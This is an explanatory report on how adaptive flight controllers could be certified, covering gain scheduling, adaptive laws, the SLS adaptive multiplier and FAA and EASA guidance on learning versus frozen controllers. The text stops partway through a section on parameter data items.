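# Adaptive flight controllers and certification: whether learning must be frozen inside the approved flight envelope

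## How adaptive flight control works and what a certificate covers

An adaptive flight controller adjusts its own parameters in flight, using measurements of how the aircraft is responding. Most flight controllers instead keep the parameters that engineers chose and tested on the ground. Engineers have worked on adaptive control since at least the 1960s. An aircraft in service can differ from its designers' model because of damage, a failed part, an unusual load or an error in the model, and an adaptive controller might handle differences that a fixed one could not.

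Civil aviation authorities, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approve an aircraft based on evidence about one fixed design. That evidence covers the controller as it was during the tests. If the controller has since changed itself, someone has to decide whether the approval still holds and justify that decision.

### Feedback, gain scheduling and adaptation

A flight controller works by feedback. The pilot or autopilot commands, say, a bank angle of 10 degrees, and sensors measure the actual bank angle. The controller subtracts the actual angle from the commanded one to get the error, then uses the error and its recent history to compute how far to move the control surfaces. This cycle repeats many times a second. In the simplest case, the controller multiplies the error by a fixed number called a gain. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 10 degrees produces 5 degrees of aileron.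 The aircraft is sluggish if the gain is too small, and if it is too large, the aircraft overshoots and can start swinging more and more widely until control is lost.

No single gain suits a whole flight. The force on a deflected surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so a deflection that barely turns the aircraft on approach can turn it violently at high speed. The usual remedy is gain scheduling, in which engineers work out parameters for many flight conditions in advance and store them in a table. The software looks them up in flight by speed, altitude or similar measurements. The computer scientist Rushby writes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that there are often as many as 30 schedules. Each needs certifying, and the software has to move smoothly between them.

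*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes adaptive from non-adaptive controllers by how they get their parameters. Researchers at Honeywell and NASA wrote the study for the FAA, which issued it as report TC-16/4 but not as policy. If the parameters come from prior analysis and the software only looks them up, as in a gain-scheduled controller, the controller is non-adaptive, however often the values change. If the software refines the parameters using the aircraft's measured performance, the controller is adaptive. In effect, it continues the design work in flight by measuring how well the aircraft is meeting a performance goal, altering a parameter slightly, and measuring again.

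This matters for approval because engineers can examine a table entry by entry. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their analysis because existing software standards already deal with a limited set of predetermined states. Adaptive parameters are real numbers that can take infinitely many values, even within a narrow range, so no test programme can try them all. The correct output for a test is also hard to specify, because it depends on the parameters, which depend on what the controller has learned so far, and the tester may have no way to observe that.

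A fixed controller has to work acceptably across a range of conditions, so it is seldom the best one for any of them. An adaptive controller can tune itself to current conditions. But adaptation may add nothing where engineers already know the aircraft's behaviour well, and if it takes too long to settle, it can leave the aircraft less robust than a fixed design would. The controller can also adapt to sensor noise instead of to the aircraft.

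### Direct, indirect and augmenting adaptation

Direct adaptation adjusts the controller's gains using the tracking error, without estimating what has changed about the aircraft. A reference model in the software calculates how an ideal aircraft would respond to the same command. The software subtracts this ideal response from the measured one to get the tracking error, and a formula called the adaptive law changes the gains in the direction that reduces it.

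Indirect adaptation compares the movements of the control surfaces with the aircraft's response to estimate physical quantities, such as the aerodynamic coefficients that relate a deflection to a turning force. It then calculates the gains from those estimates. Estimating physical coefficients is useful because engineers can often say in advance which values are plausible. For direct schemes, which adjust the gains without this step, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible to set bounds on the parameters or to define a baseline to return to if the adaptation fails. Some designs combine the two methods.

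Adaptive augmentation keeps a fixed controller as the baseline and applies an adaptive correction to its output. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018), a NASA presentation, describes adaptive flight control in general as a robust fixed baseline plus an adaptive part. The correction is usually an added signal, but it is a multiplier in the best-documented recent example, the controller of NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket built for the Artemis Moon missions.

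VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give the rule by which the multiplier k changes. Leaving aside its limits and simplifying one filter, it comes to this:

(1/c) × (rate of change of k) = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

When k equals 1, the fixed controller's command passes through unchanged. yₑ measures how far the rocket is departing from its reference model, so a sluggish response pushes k up. yₛ measures rapid oscillation in the commands, a sign that the controller may be shaking the structure or the fuel in the tanks, and it pushes k down. Kₑ and Kₛ are constants that set the strength of these two effects, and c sets how fast k changes. The last term pulls k back towards 1 when the other two fade, which returns the rocket to its fixed controller. If the two measurements hold steady, k settles at 1 + Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ. In the early design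 the engineers also kept k between 0.5 and 2.0, because halving or doubling the gain corresponds to the 6-decibel margin already in their guidelines for fixed controllers.

The controller in the example adapts only one number for each axis of rotation, and an engineer can picture what that number does. A neural network that adjusts many weights at once is adaptive in the same sense but far harder to reason about.

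### What approval attaches to

In civil aviation, regulators approve a type design, which defines an aircraft model, including its software. A manufacturer needs further approval to change the type design. In this report, "recertification" means that further approval and any evidence the change requires.

The central safety rule for equipment on large transport aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). It requires equipment that the aircraft needs for certification to perform as intended under the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions. It also requires failures with more serious consequences to be less likely. A hazardous failure condition must be extremely remote, while a catastrophic one must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single failure. The FAA amended this rule and the one on flight control systems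 in a final rule published on 27 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

Those requirements set a result that the applicant must show the aircraft achieves. They don't prescribe a design or mention learning. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, describes one acceptable way to show compliance and leaves applicants free to propose others. In principle, a manufacturer could seek approval for an adaptive controller under the existing rule, but the hard part would be showing that the aircraft achieves the required result.

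Industry standards describe the process manufacturers usually follow. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. They then use the severity of that effect to assign an assurance level, which sets how rigorous the function's development must be. The levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where failure has no effect on safety. Software that moves an airliner's primary control surfaces can easily fall under level A.

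SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the aircraft and its systems as a whole, including whether the engineers have written the right requirements and whether the finished design meets them. The FAA's formal recognition still applies to the previous edition, ARP4754A, according to *ARP4754B Explained*, a page by Jama Software, which sells requirements-management software. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers only the software. It sets out how to show that the code does what its requirements state, on the assumption that those requirements are correct and complete.

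Adaptive control makes that assumption problematic. A programmer can implement a bad adaptive law perfectly, and the code would still satisfy DO-178C. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that software assurance alone cannot make an adaptive system safe, and that engineers must first establish its essential properties at the system level, mostly by mathematical analysis. They thought the present framework could accommodate this without major change, but conceded that some of the necessary techniques did not yet exist. Nguyen is less hopeful about the standard itself and lists its lack of provisions for adaptive flight control as a gap in certification. The two positions are compatible, because a framework can accept evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

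An adaptive controller can learn by changing a few numbers in memory while every instruction in the flight computer stays identical to the approved version. Comparing the installed software with the approved software would therefore not reveal that the controller's behaviour has changed. Whether the certificate still describes the aircraft depends on whether the original evidence covered the current values of those numbers.

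### Three things called an envelope

Engineers often say that an adaptive controller is safe "inside the envelope", and the phrase can refer to quite different limits.

The flight envelope is the familiar one: the speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes within which the aircraft may fly.

A second set of limits concerns the state of the aircraft. All certification evidence rests on some assumption about that state, at minimum that the wings are whole. The assumption allows for ordinary variation, and designers build in margins for dents, dirt, fresh paint and uneven loading. But when Rushby tried to state what damage a controller should be certified to handle, he found the results nearly useless. "Any part of any one flight surface" leaves open whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping in the wind. "Any one actuator" is clear, but a manufacturer would do better to build in more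 tolerance to actuator faults. He concluded that certification may as well assume an undamaged aeroplane.

The certified envelope consists of the flight envelope together with the assumed aircraft conditions, and covers the situations in which safe behaviour was shown at approval. An airliner that loses part of its tail in level cruise has left the certified envelope, even if its speed and height haven't changed.

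The parameter range is the set of limits within which the controller's adaptive law may move its parameters, such as 0.5 and 2.0 in the early SLS design. The parameters can reach those limits on an intact aircraft in calm cruise if the adaptive law has been fitting noise, and they can stay well within them on a badly damaged aircraft. The range is also only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Engineers may prove that every gain in the range keeps an intact aircraft stable, but that proof gives little assurance about the same aircraft with half an elevator missing. Nguyen notes that bounding the parameters improves robustness, but stability can still fail if the aircraft's dynamics change substantially.

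### What it can mean to freeze a controller

"Freezing" is just as slippery, and two people who agree that learning must be frozen in normal flight may have different machines in mind.

In the strictest sense of "frozen", the controller does not learn in service. Its parameters or tables are fixed at approval, even if learning produced them. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls such a system "learned AI", as opposed to "learning AI", and the FAA expects to assure the two differently. Wilkinson and colleagues give an example from outside flight control. Goodrich and Barron Associates trained a neural network to convert fuel-tank sensor signals into a fuel quantity, which had previously required a very large lookup table. They trained it on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, checked it against verification data, and bounded its behaviour mathematically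 between the test points. They then fixed the weights, so the network became a fixed, though opaque, calculation. One of the safety conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues draw from the case is proof that the means of updating the network is disabled, so that it cannot start learning again by accident.

A looser sense of "frozen" permits learning after a trigger. The aircraft flies on its approved parameters until a pilot's command or a fault detector allows adaptation to begin. Until then, the original evidence covers everything the controller does. The drawback is that the controller starts learning during an emergency. It learns from the aircraft's motion, so if the aircraft is flying steadily, the controller may have to add small test movements.

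Learning in the background avoids the cold start. The adaptive law runs throughout the flight and keeps updated parameters ready, but these have no authority over the control surfaces until a trigger activates them. The example controller that Wilkinson and colleagues analysed works this way, and they recommend the early learning because it removes the need for test movements. However, the stored parameters depend on everything the aircraft has done since learning began, so the trigger activates a combination that no one has tested, and a sudden switch could itself jolt the aircraft. They therefore propose a gradual fade from one set of parameters to the other. They also propose a threshold below which the controller ignores its inputs, so that the parameters do not drift away from a good solution during hours of smooth cruise.

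Whether background learning counts as frozen depends on whether one is concerned with the aircraft's behavior or its software. The aircraft behaves exactly as approved until the trigger activates, which may never happen, but the software changes constantly.

### Where adaptive control is in use

In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues reported that adaptive controllers of the types they surveyed had not been used in any commercial aircraft. The applications they listed were all military or research projects, and only the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a Boeing kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, was in production. Two years later, Nguyen stated that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for use in commercial airspace. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA treats systems that learn in operation as ongoing research topics and suggests that they may need new regulations. These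 documents don't rule out a later certification, but the roadmap contains no procedure for one.

The clearest operational use of adaptive control on a large vehicle is on the SLS. Its adaptive multiplier was active throughout the powered ascent of Artemis I, the rocket's uncrewed first flight, on 16 November 2022. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the multiplier generally stayed within 10 per cent of 1. In yaw, it moved further from 1 between about 110 and 130 seconds after launch because the boosters produced uneven thrust as they burned out, as simulations had predicted. The engineers had designed the multiplier to do very little on a healthy rocket and to help only when something had gone badly wrong. The flight is therefore good evidence that the adaptive part did no harm in normal conditions, but it did not test whether the multiplier could save a failing rocket.

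The same rocket type carried four astronauts on 1 April 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration*. VanZwieten and colleagues wrote three years earlier, so their evidence covers only the uncrewed launch. NASA itself decides whether its rockets are ready to fly. The SLS has no FAA type certificate, and its success does not show how a manufacturer would obtain one for an adaptive airliner.

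### Five proposed answers

Engineers and regulators have five broad ways of reconciling a controller that changes with a certificate that does not:

1. Freeze the controller: engineers may use learning to design it, but they fix every parameter before approval and keep it fixed in service.
2. Re-approve each change on the ground: the manufacturer collects data in service, updates the controller offline, and obtains approval for each new version before it flies.
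3. Certify the learning rule: the authority approves the adaptive law and its parameter range, on proof that no value the law can reach will make the aircraft unsafe.
4. Allow learning only outside the certified envelope: a fixed controller flies the aircraft in every approved condition, and adaptation takes effect only once damage or an upset has carried the aircraft beyond them.
5. Rely on a certified monitor: an adaptive controller without full certification flies the aircraft, while approved software checks its limits and switches to an approved fallback controller when one is threatened.

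## The case for freezing the controller

If the controller changes its own gains during a flight, the manufacturer's evidence is about an earlier version of the controller. People can want the controller frozen for this reason without believing that adaptation is dangerous.

The FAA, its European counterpart and the committee writing the industry standard for machine learning all start from a fixed model, although none of them was writing mainly about classical adaptive control.

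### What the authorities have written

In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA expects its existing performance-based rules to be adequate for learned AI, which engineers can assess before it enters service. It writes that "it is not possible to qualify each version" of learning AI, which keeps changing in service, and that the safety case would have to address the learning itself.

The FAA is cautious because a system that adapts in service may adapt for the worse and become less safe than it was at approval. It may also learn something inaccurate, or something that is true only of one unusual flight. The FAA suggests that any new regulations might call for active monitoring or "recurrent certification", but it does not describe how either would work. It gave learning AI a lower priority than learned AI and expected the subject to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at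 least mid-2027. No item in the roadmap's timetable mentions learning AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits machine learning by assurance level in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024 as early, non-binding guidance. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known right answers, only where no item in the machine-learning part of a system is at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA left reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a reward, to a later issue. A manufacturer cannot avoid the limits by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because EASA allows no reduction in assurance level for items inside the machine-learning part. EASA explains that experience is still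 limited, and that there is not yet any expected way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

EASA has since begun to turn guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA (2026) describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The notice is general, and a manufacturer would look for flight-control requirements in the rules for individual parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA would issue a second notice in 2026 to add the framework to those rules. That notice was still to come on 10 September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Comments on the first notice had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them.

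In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and covers automation that may run with no human present. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't in itself allow learning in flight, since engineers can train software in a simulator and freeze it before installation.

The draft industry standard is stricter still. SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019, and its draft is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only non-adaptive machine learning, trained offline by supervised learning, up to level C. If the safety assessment puts a function at level B or A, the applicant cannot use the standard. The committee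 lists the exclusion of online learning among its ways of limiting risk. In its view a deployed model is simply software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and that leaves no room for a model that changes after it is qualified.

The committee missed its June 2026 target for publishing ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with the next meeting on 7 December 2026 and a publication target of 31 December. A study of how reinforcement learning would fit the standard is due in mid-2027. Even after publication, the authorities would still have to recognise the standard. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises how engineers develop a model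 at the expense of evaluating the model that flies.

### Whether this applies to classical adaptive control

All of these documents concern machine learning. The adaptive multiplier on the SLS is a short formula that engineers wrote by hand and can explain term by term, so it is fair to doubt whether rules for neural networks apply to it.

The FAA defines AI as a machine-based system that makes estimations, predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to cover almost any automatic controller. In a footnote, it distinguishes learned AI, whose algorithm is "under the direct control of the designer", from learning AI, which adapts in the operational environment, as an adaptive controller does. Elsewhere, though, the FAA attributes the special difficulty of AI to its implementation being learned instead of designed, as with a network whose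 thousands of weights no one can trace to a requirement. An adaptive law is designed, and an engineer can trace every term of it, but this isn't true of the values its parameters take in flight.

The European documents are no clearer. EASA confines Issue 2 to machine learning and says that rule-based algorithms which are already certified are not its target. That exemption is little help to an adaptive law for airliners, since Nguyen knew of none certified for commercial airspace in 2018. EASA's types of learning do not settle whether an adaptive law counts as machine learning. Indirect adaptation looks a good deal like supervised learning because it fits coefficients to measured data, but direct adaptation fits none of the types neatly. The first issue of ED-324 would exclude a neural network that adapts in flight, and an adaptive law with no machine learning is outside the standard's subject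 altogether, but leaving a technology out of a standard does not ban it.

A classical adaptive controller could therefore still be certified through 14 CFR 25.1309, but these documents contain no method for doing so. The FAA's main reason for separating learning AI from learned AI also applies to the classical controller. Changes to ten gains produce new versions just as changes to ten thousand weights do, and the FAA cannot qualify each version because the versions appear after it has finished its work.

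### Evidence about one configuration

As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance, certification does not automatically carry over when a manufacturer moves an approved neural network to a different processor, even if the weights stay the same. The manufacturer must analyse the effect of the move and work out which objectives it has to meet again. An advocate of freezing can reasonably ask why a controller whose weights have changed should face an easier test.

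The measurements that the FAA has told companies it will expect also support freezing the controller. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the conditions it was built for, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes of input, and the completeness of the data behind it. Most of these are measurements of one fixed function. For example, if the simple bank-angle controller has a gain of 0.5, a sensor error of one degree moves the aileron by half a degree. If the controller raises its gain to 1, the same error moves the aileron by a full degree, and the sensitivity figure in the certification file is wrong by a factor of two.

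Freezing the controllers also keeps them identical across a fleet. An airline's forty new aircraft may leave the factory with identical controllers, but if those controllers adapt and keep what they learn, they will all be different within a year. Engineers can then learn little about the rest of the fleet from a fault report on one aircraft. An accident investigator needs to know the parameters at the moment of the accident and can't get them from the computer's part number. If the controllers are frozen, a defect in one is present in all forty, but one investigation and one correction are enough. The FAA points out that aviation regulation relies on the designer taking responsibility for the design, and it is easier to hold a company responsible for a design it finished than for one that keeps changing in service.

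Freezing has also produced at least one working precedent. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional calculation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is only level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, training data, training process and test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the two sides then agreed on a way of showing compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle novel questions on a single project. The precedent is limited because the network only advises on altitude and does not move a control surface such as a rudder. Still, the FAA could examine a fixed network. If the network had updated itself in flight, the test results would no longer have described the version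 in use.

### The states nobody can test

Wilkinson and colleagues point out that adaptive parameters can take infinitely many values. Airspeed can too, and nobody tests every value of it, but a small calculation shows why the parameters are harder to test.

If a controller adapts ten parameters and engineers test only ten values of each, there are 10 billion combinations. A computer that simulates one combination per second would need about 317 years to run them all.

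More computers would help. Ten thousand processors would get through the list in under twelve days, but one run per setting covers only a single manoeuvre in a single flight condition. If the engineers want even 1,000 combinations of speed, altitude, loading and gust for each setting, the same processors need about 32 years. Ten more parameters would multiply that time by 10 billion. On the same assumptions, a frozen controller needs the 1,000 runs only once, and one computer can do them in 17 minutes.

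The number of states is a very strong objection to a large adaptive network but only a mild one to the SLS controller, which adapts one multiplier for each of three axes. Testing ten values of each multiplier gives 1,000 combinations. Running each combination under 1,000 flight conditions takes a million runs, or about twelve days on a single computer.

Even for three multipliers, two gaps remain. The runs don't directly test values between the grid points, so engineers need some further argument that the aircraft behaves similarly there. More awkwardly, simulations that hold the parameters fixed leave out the adaptation, and a system that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable as it moves among them. A playground swing, for example, comes to rest if the rider stays crouched or stays standing, but goes higher and higher if the rider alternates between the two at the right moments.

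Adaptation also makes it harder to define a passing test result. In the bank-angle example, an error of 10 degrees and a fixed gain of 0.5 should produce 5 degrees of aileron, so a tester who sees 7 has found a fault. If an adaptive multiplier can scale that command by anything from 0.5 to 2, the correct answer could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 degrees. If the tester can read the multiplier from the computer's memory and finds 1.4, then 7 degrees matches the formula, but the test confirms only that the computer multiplied correctly, not that 1.4 was the right multiplier.

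It is harder to determine whether the multiplier should have been 1.4, because that depends on all the data the adaptive law has received since it began to learn. In a laboratory, the tester has that data and can run it through an independent copy of the law. Nobody has a complete record for an aircraft that has kept its learned parameters through three years of gusts, repairs and noisy sensors. The tester can still check whether the aircraft stays safe with the multiplier at 1.4, but that means assessing the whole aircraft in all its conditions, which again requires the long list of simulations.

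### What flying hours can prove

A manufacturer might hope to skip all this and let the controller prove itself in the air. The rule requires a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally take to mean less than about one in a billion flight hours. Suppose that failures arrive at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 10⁻⁹, the manufacturer has to fly for so long that a controller with exactly that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

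e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to log the required 3 billion or so hours without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Frozen controllers fail this test as well. No manufacturer flies a new airliner for 3 billion hours before approval, and the authorities don't ask for it. They accept a mixture of design analysis, traceable requirements, reviews and selected tests, which works because everyone involved is examining the same well-defined object. The adaptive law is also well defined, so the calculation doesn't rule out a mathematical proof about it, but it does rule out using a long, uneventful trial as a substitute for that proof.

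Lower assurance levels require far fewer test hours. For a major failure, which corresponds to level C, the usual limit is about one per 100,000 hours, and the formula requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each could accumulate that in a year. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate. If the controller changes throughout the year, its first and last hours are not samples of the same system, and the manufacturer needs a separate justification for adding them together. These figures are consistent with the draft standard's limit of level C for fixed models, though SAE International and EUROCAE justify the limit by the novelty of the technology.

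### Showing that learning is off

A developer who freezes the controller must also prove that it is frozen. Wilkinson and colleagues made this a safety condition for Goodrich's fuel-gauging network. The cleanest way to meet it is to leave the training code out of the flight software and keep the weights in memory that the running program cannot write to. Each time it starts, the computer can also calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole program and its parameters, and compare it with the approved value. A change to even one weight will almost certainly change the checksum.

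This comparison is useless for an adaptive controller where it is most needed, because the parameters are supposed to differ from the approved ones. Background learning is an intermediate case. The code that updates the parameters is running, so someone has to prove that none of its output can reach the control surfaces before the trigger. Engineers might manage that by strictly separating the learning code from the control code. That is harder to prove than the absence of learning code, and a strict advocate of freezing would insist on leaving the learning code out.

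### Frozen networks are not fully tested either

Critics of this position have a good reply, which is that freezing a neural network does not make it testable in the way ordinary software is. Engineers measure how much of ordinary software's code their tests have run, and any code left unrun shows them that they have missed something. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent. The inputs are also real numbers, so nobody can test them all. Critics therefore ask why authorities that accept an infinite range of inputs could not also accept the infinite range of networks that learning might produce.

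EASA seems to accept the premise. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of the draft Issue 3, reports that EASA openly gives up on verifying every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty, with a declared set of conditions in which the system may operate.

Advocates of freezing can accept all this and still prefer one unlimited source of uncertainty to two. With the weights fixed, the only unknown is how a known function responds to untried inputs. Engineers can reduce that uncertainty by testing on fresh data, by bounding the output between test points as Goodrich did, or by analysing the weights mathematically. Their findings remain true of that network for as long as it is in service. If it gives a bad answer in flight, they can reproduce the error later by feeding it the same recorded input, whereas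 an adaptive network may have changed by then.

The authorities are also cautious about frozen networks, which weakens the charge of a double standard. EASA excludes them from levels A and B, the most critical, for now, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind ED-324 has not agreed on guidance for those levels. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of research that ran until September 2024, names autonomous flight control as a promising use and describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications confidently.

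Freezing a neural network removes the objection that the controller will change after approval, but the objections to networks in general remain. Neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard yet provides a way to qualify a frozen network at level A, where an airliner's primary flight controls can easily fall. A gain schedule is therefore still the surer choice.

### The price of freezing

Freezing the controller gives up any help that adaptation might have given a damaged aircraft. Advocates of freezing can answer that an adaptive controller which is always active adds risk to every flight but helps on very few. Suppose, for illustration, that damage only an adaptive controller could handle occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and that adaptation saves the aircraft half the time. Adaptation then prevents one accident every 20 million hours. To improve safety overall, it must cause accidents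 less often than that when the aircraft is undamaged, and showing this by flying alone would take about 60 million hours without an accident caused by adaptation.

Certification has traditionally given little weight to the accidents that a system might prevent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft Issue 3 would change this somewhat by lowering the required assurance level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, which can easily include the failure of an airliner's primary flight controller.

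## The case for re-approving each change on the ground

A frozen controller can still be updated during the life of the aircraft. Manufacturers already change approved flight software, and the authorities have a procedure for approving the changes. The FAA's 2024 roadmap applies the same idea to learned AI. A company may record data in service, train the AI further on the ground and release each new version after it goes through safety assurance.

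Such a controller learns only between flights, so a purist could object that it isn't adaptive at all. But that learning may be enough to account for some of the differences between a real aircraft and its designers' model.

### One gain through the procedure

Suppose an aircraft using the bank-angle controller, with its gain of 0.5, starts carrying equipment pods near its wingtips, which raise its resistance to rolling by 20 per cent. The same aileron deflection now produces only 83 per cent of the rolling acceleration (1/1.2), so the aircraft is sluggish, though still within its approved limits. The flight computer keeps the gain at 0.5 but records the commanded bank angle, the actual angle and the aileron movement. On the ground, engineers run an adaptive law on the recordings and get a gain of 0.6, which would restore the original response because 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

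The manufacturer must first classify the change. Under the US rules in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Almost every other change is major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the FAA any data. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and every area it affects meet the requirements, and certify that it has complied.

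European guidance makes it hard to classify a new gain as a minor change. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* page, which contains the European rules on design changes, lists gain adjustments that worsen handling as an example of a major change. Raising the gain to 0.6 improves the handling, so that example may not apply. But the guidance also classifies a change as major if it affects a function whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, and roll control on an airliner very likely is one. The manufacturer can ask EASA to reclassify the change as minor if it can justify the request.

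The next step is a documented impact analysis, which ARP4754B requires, according to Jama Software. It sorts the parts of the system into new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected. The gain is modified. The autopilot is affected because it turns the aircraft through this controller, and the aileron actuators are affected because they will now work harder. The cabin pressure system is unaffected. Structural engineers may also need to check that faster aileron movements do not shake the wing, so changing one number can make work for several departments.

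The learning process adds to the work of re-approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects developers to be able to trace each version of a machine-learning model from the raw data, through training, to the installed version. A change to the development environment also calls for an impact analysis. If the manufacturer used a neural network instead of a simple adaptive law, even a new release of the training software could require analysis before anyone examined the new weights.

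Engineers then re-verify the affected software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes this step for software approved under older editions of DO-178. The impact analysis determines which tests and reviews will show that the modified software still performs its function. The developer carries them out and summarises the results for the FAA. On the assumptions used earlier, one computer could repeat 1,000 simulations of the new gain in 17 minutes, so computing time is unlikely to delay the update. Reviews, laboratory tests, any flight tests and the authority's examination take longer.

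Re-verification would also show that the new gain does not suit every aircraft. Raising a gain by 20 per cent adds about 1.6 decibels. With the pods fitted, this only makes up for the slower response, but without them it reduces the stability margin by 1.6 decibels, a sizeable part of a 6-decibel margin like the one in the SLS guidelines. The approval would have to specify which aircraft may use a gain of 0.6 and what happens when an operator removes the pods.

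Once the authority has approved the change, maintenance staff load the new version. The FAA asks for protection against corrupted or partial loading and for a part number that staff can check afterwards. It also asks for safeguards against accidentally enabling the loading function during flight. The FAA therefore treats loading a new version of ordinary software in the air as a hazard.

The manufacturer keeps monitoring the controller in service. The FAA includes this monitoring in the aircraft's continued operational safety programme, and notes that service data can reveal deficiencies quickly and help show how urgently they need correcting. The manufacturer can also use the data to train the next version.

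Getting the recordings off the aircraft may also need approval. One of EASA's examples of a major change is a new digital connection between the aircraft's control systems and the airline's less protected information systems, if the connection creates a security risk that needs mitigation. Some one-way links out of the protected system are exempt if the manufacturer has verified that no known attack can reverse the flow of data.

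### How quickly the aircraft may change

The FAA states that the need to assure each update limits how often updates can be made. In both the United States and Europe, an application to change a large airliner's type certificate is valid for five years, and for most smaller aircraft, three years. If the authority has not approved the change by then, the manufacturer must apply again or seek an extension, and may have to meet newer requirements. A simple change can take far less time, but these limits suggest that regulators expect some changes to take years.

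By comparison, an adaptive controller that adjusts its gain 50 times a second (a rate chosen for illustration) could make about 130 million adjustments during the ground procedure, if the procedure took only 30 days from the last recording to the loading of the new gain. Even if the procedure took one day, the controller could make about 4.3 million.

The delay hardly matters for wear. Suppose that worn hinges and actuators reduce the effect of the ailerons by 2 per cent a year, and that the manufacturer releases a new gain once a year, with each release taking a year to prepare and approve. Just before its replacement arrives, the gain in use is based on two-year-old data and is about 4 per cent too low, or roughly a third of a decibel. In general, the error is the rate at which the aircraft changes multiplied by the age of the data, and the ground procedure works as long as this error stays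 well within the controller's margin.

Damage can use up the margin immediately. A collision that tears away enough of an aileron to halve its effect has the same result as halving the gain, a loss of 6 decibels. If the damage also makes the aircraft unstable, so that a disturbance doubles every two seconds, a bank error of one degree grows to 32 degrees in ten seconds. Nobody on the ground can retrain, test and approve a controller in that time. Engineers could store gains on board for particular kinds of damage, but the damage would then have to match a case they had foreseen.

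The predictability of a change matters as well as its speed. An aircraft becomes much lighter over a few hours as it burns fuel, but engineers expect this and can put the right gains in a table before the first flight. If they know about a new payload months in advance, the manufacturer can also approve the new gain before any aircraft carries it. Learning on the ground is most useful when the change is slow but its size is unknown, as with wear or a payload that affects the aircraft more than the model predicted.

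### Approving the range and filling in the value later

The procedure would be quicker if the authority approved a set of possible changes at the start. DO-178C already has a category that might allow this, called a parameter data item. This is a set of data that influences what the software does but that engineers can manage separately from the code. A file of controller gains could be one.

DO-178C sets two verification objectives for such a file, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) explains. The forum is a user group run by RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are informational, not official guidance. The first objective applies even at level D and requires the developer to show that the file has the required structure and nothing extra, and that every value is correct and consistent with the others. The second applies at levels A, B and C and requires evidence that verification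 has covered every element.

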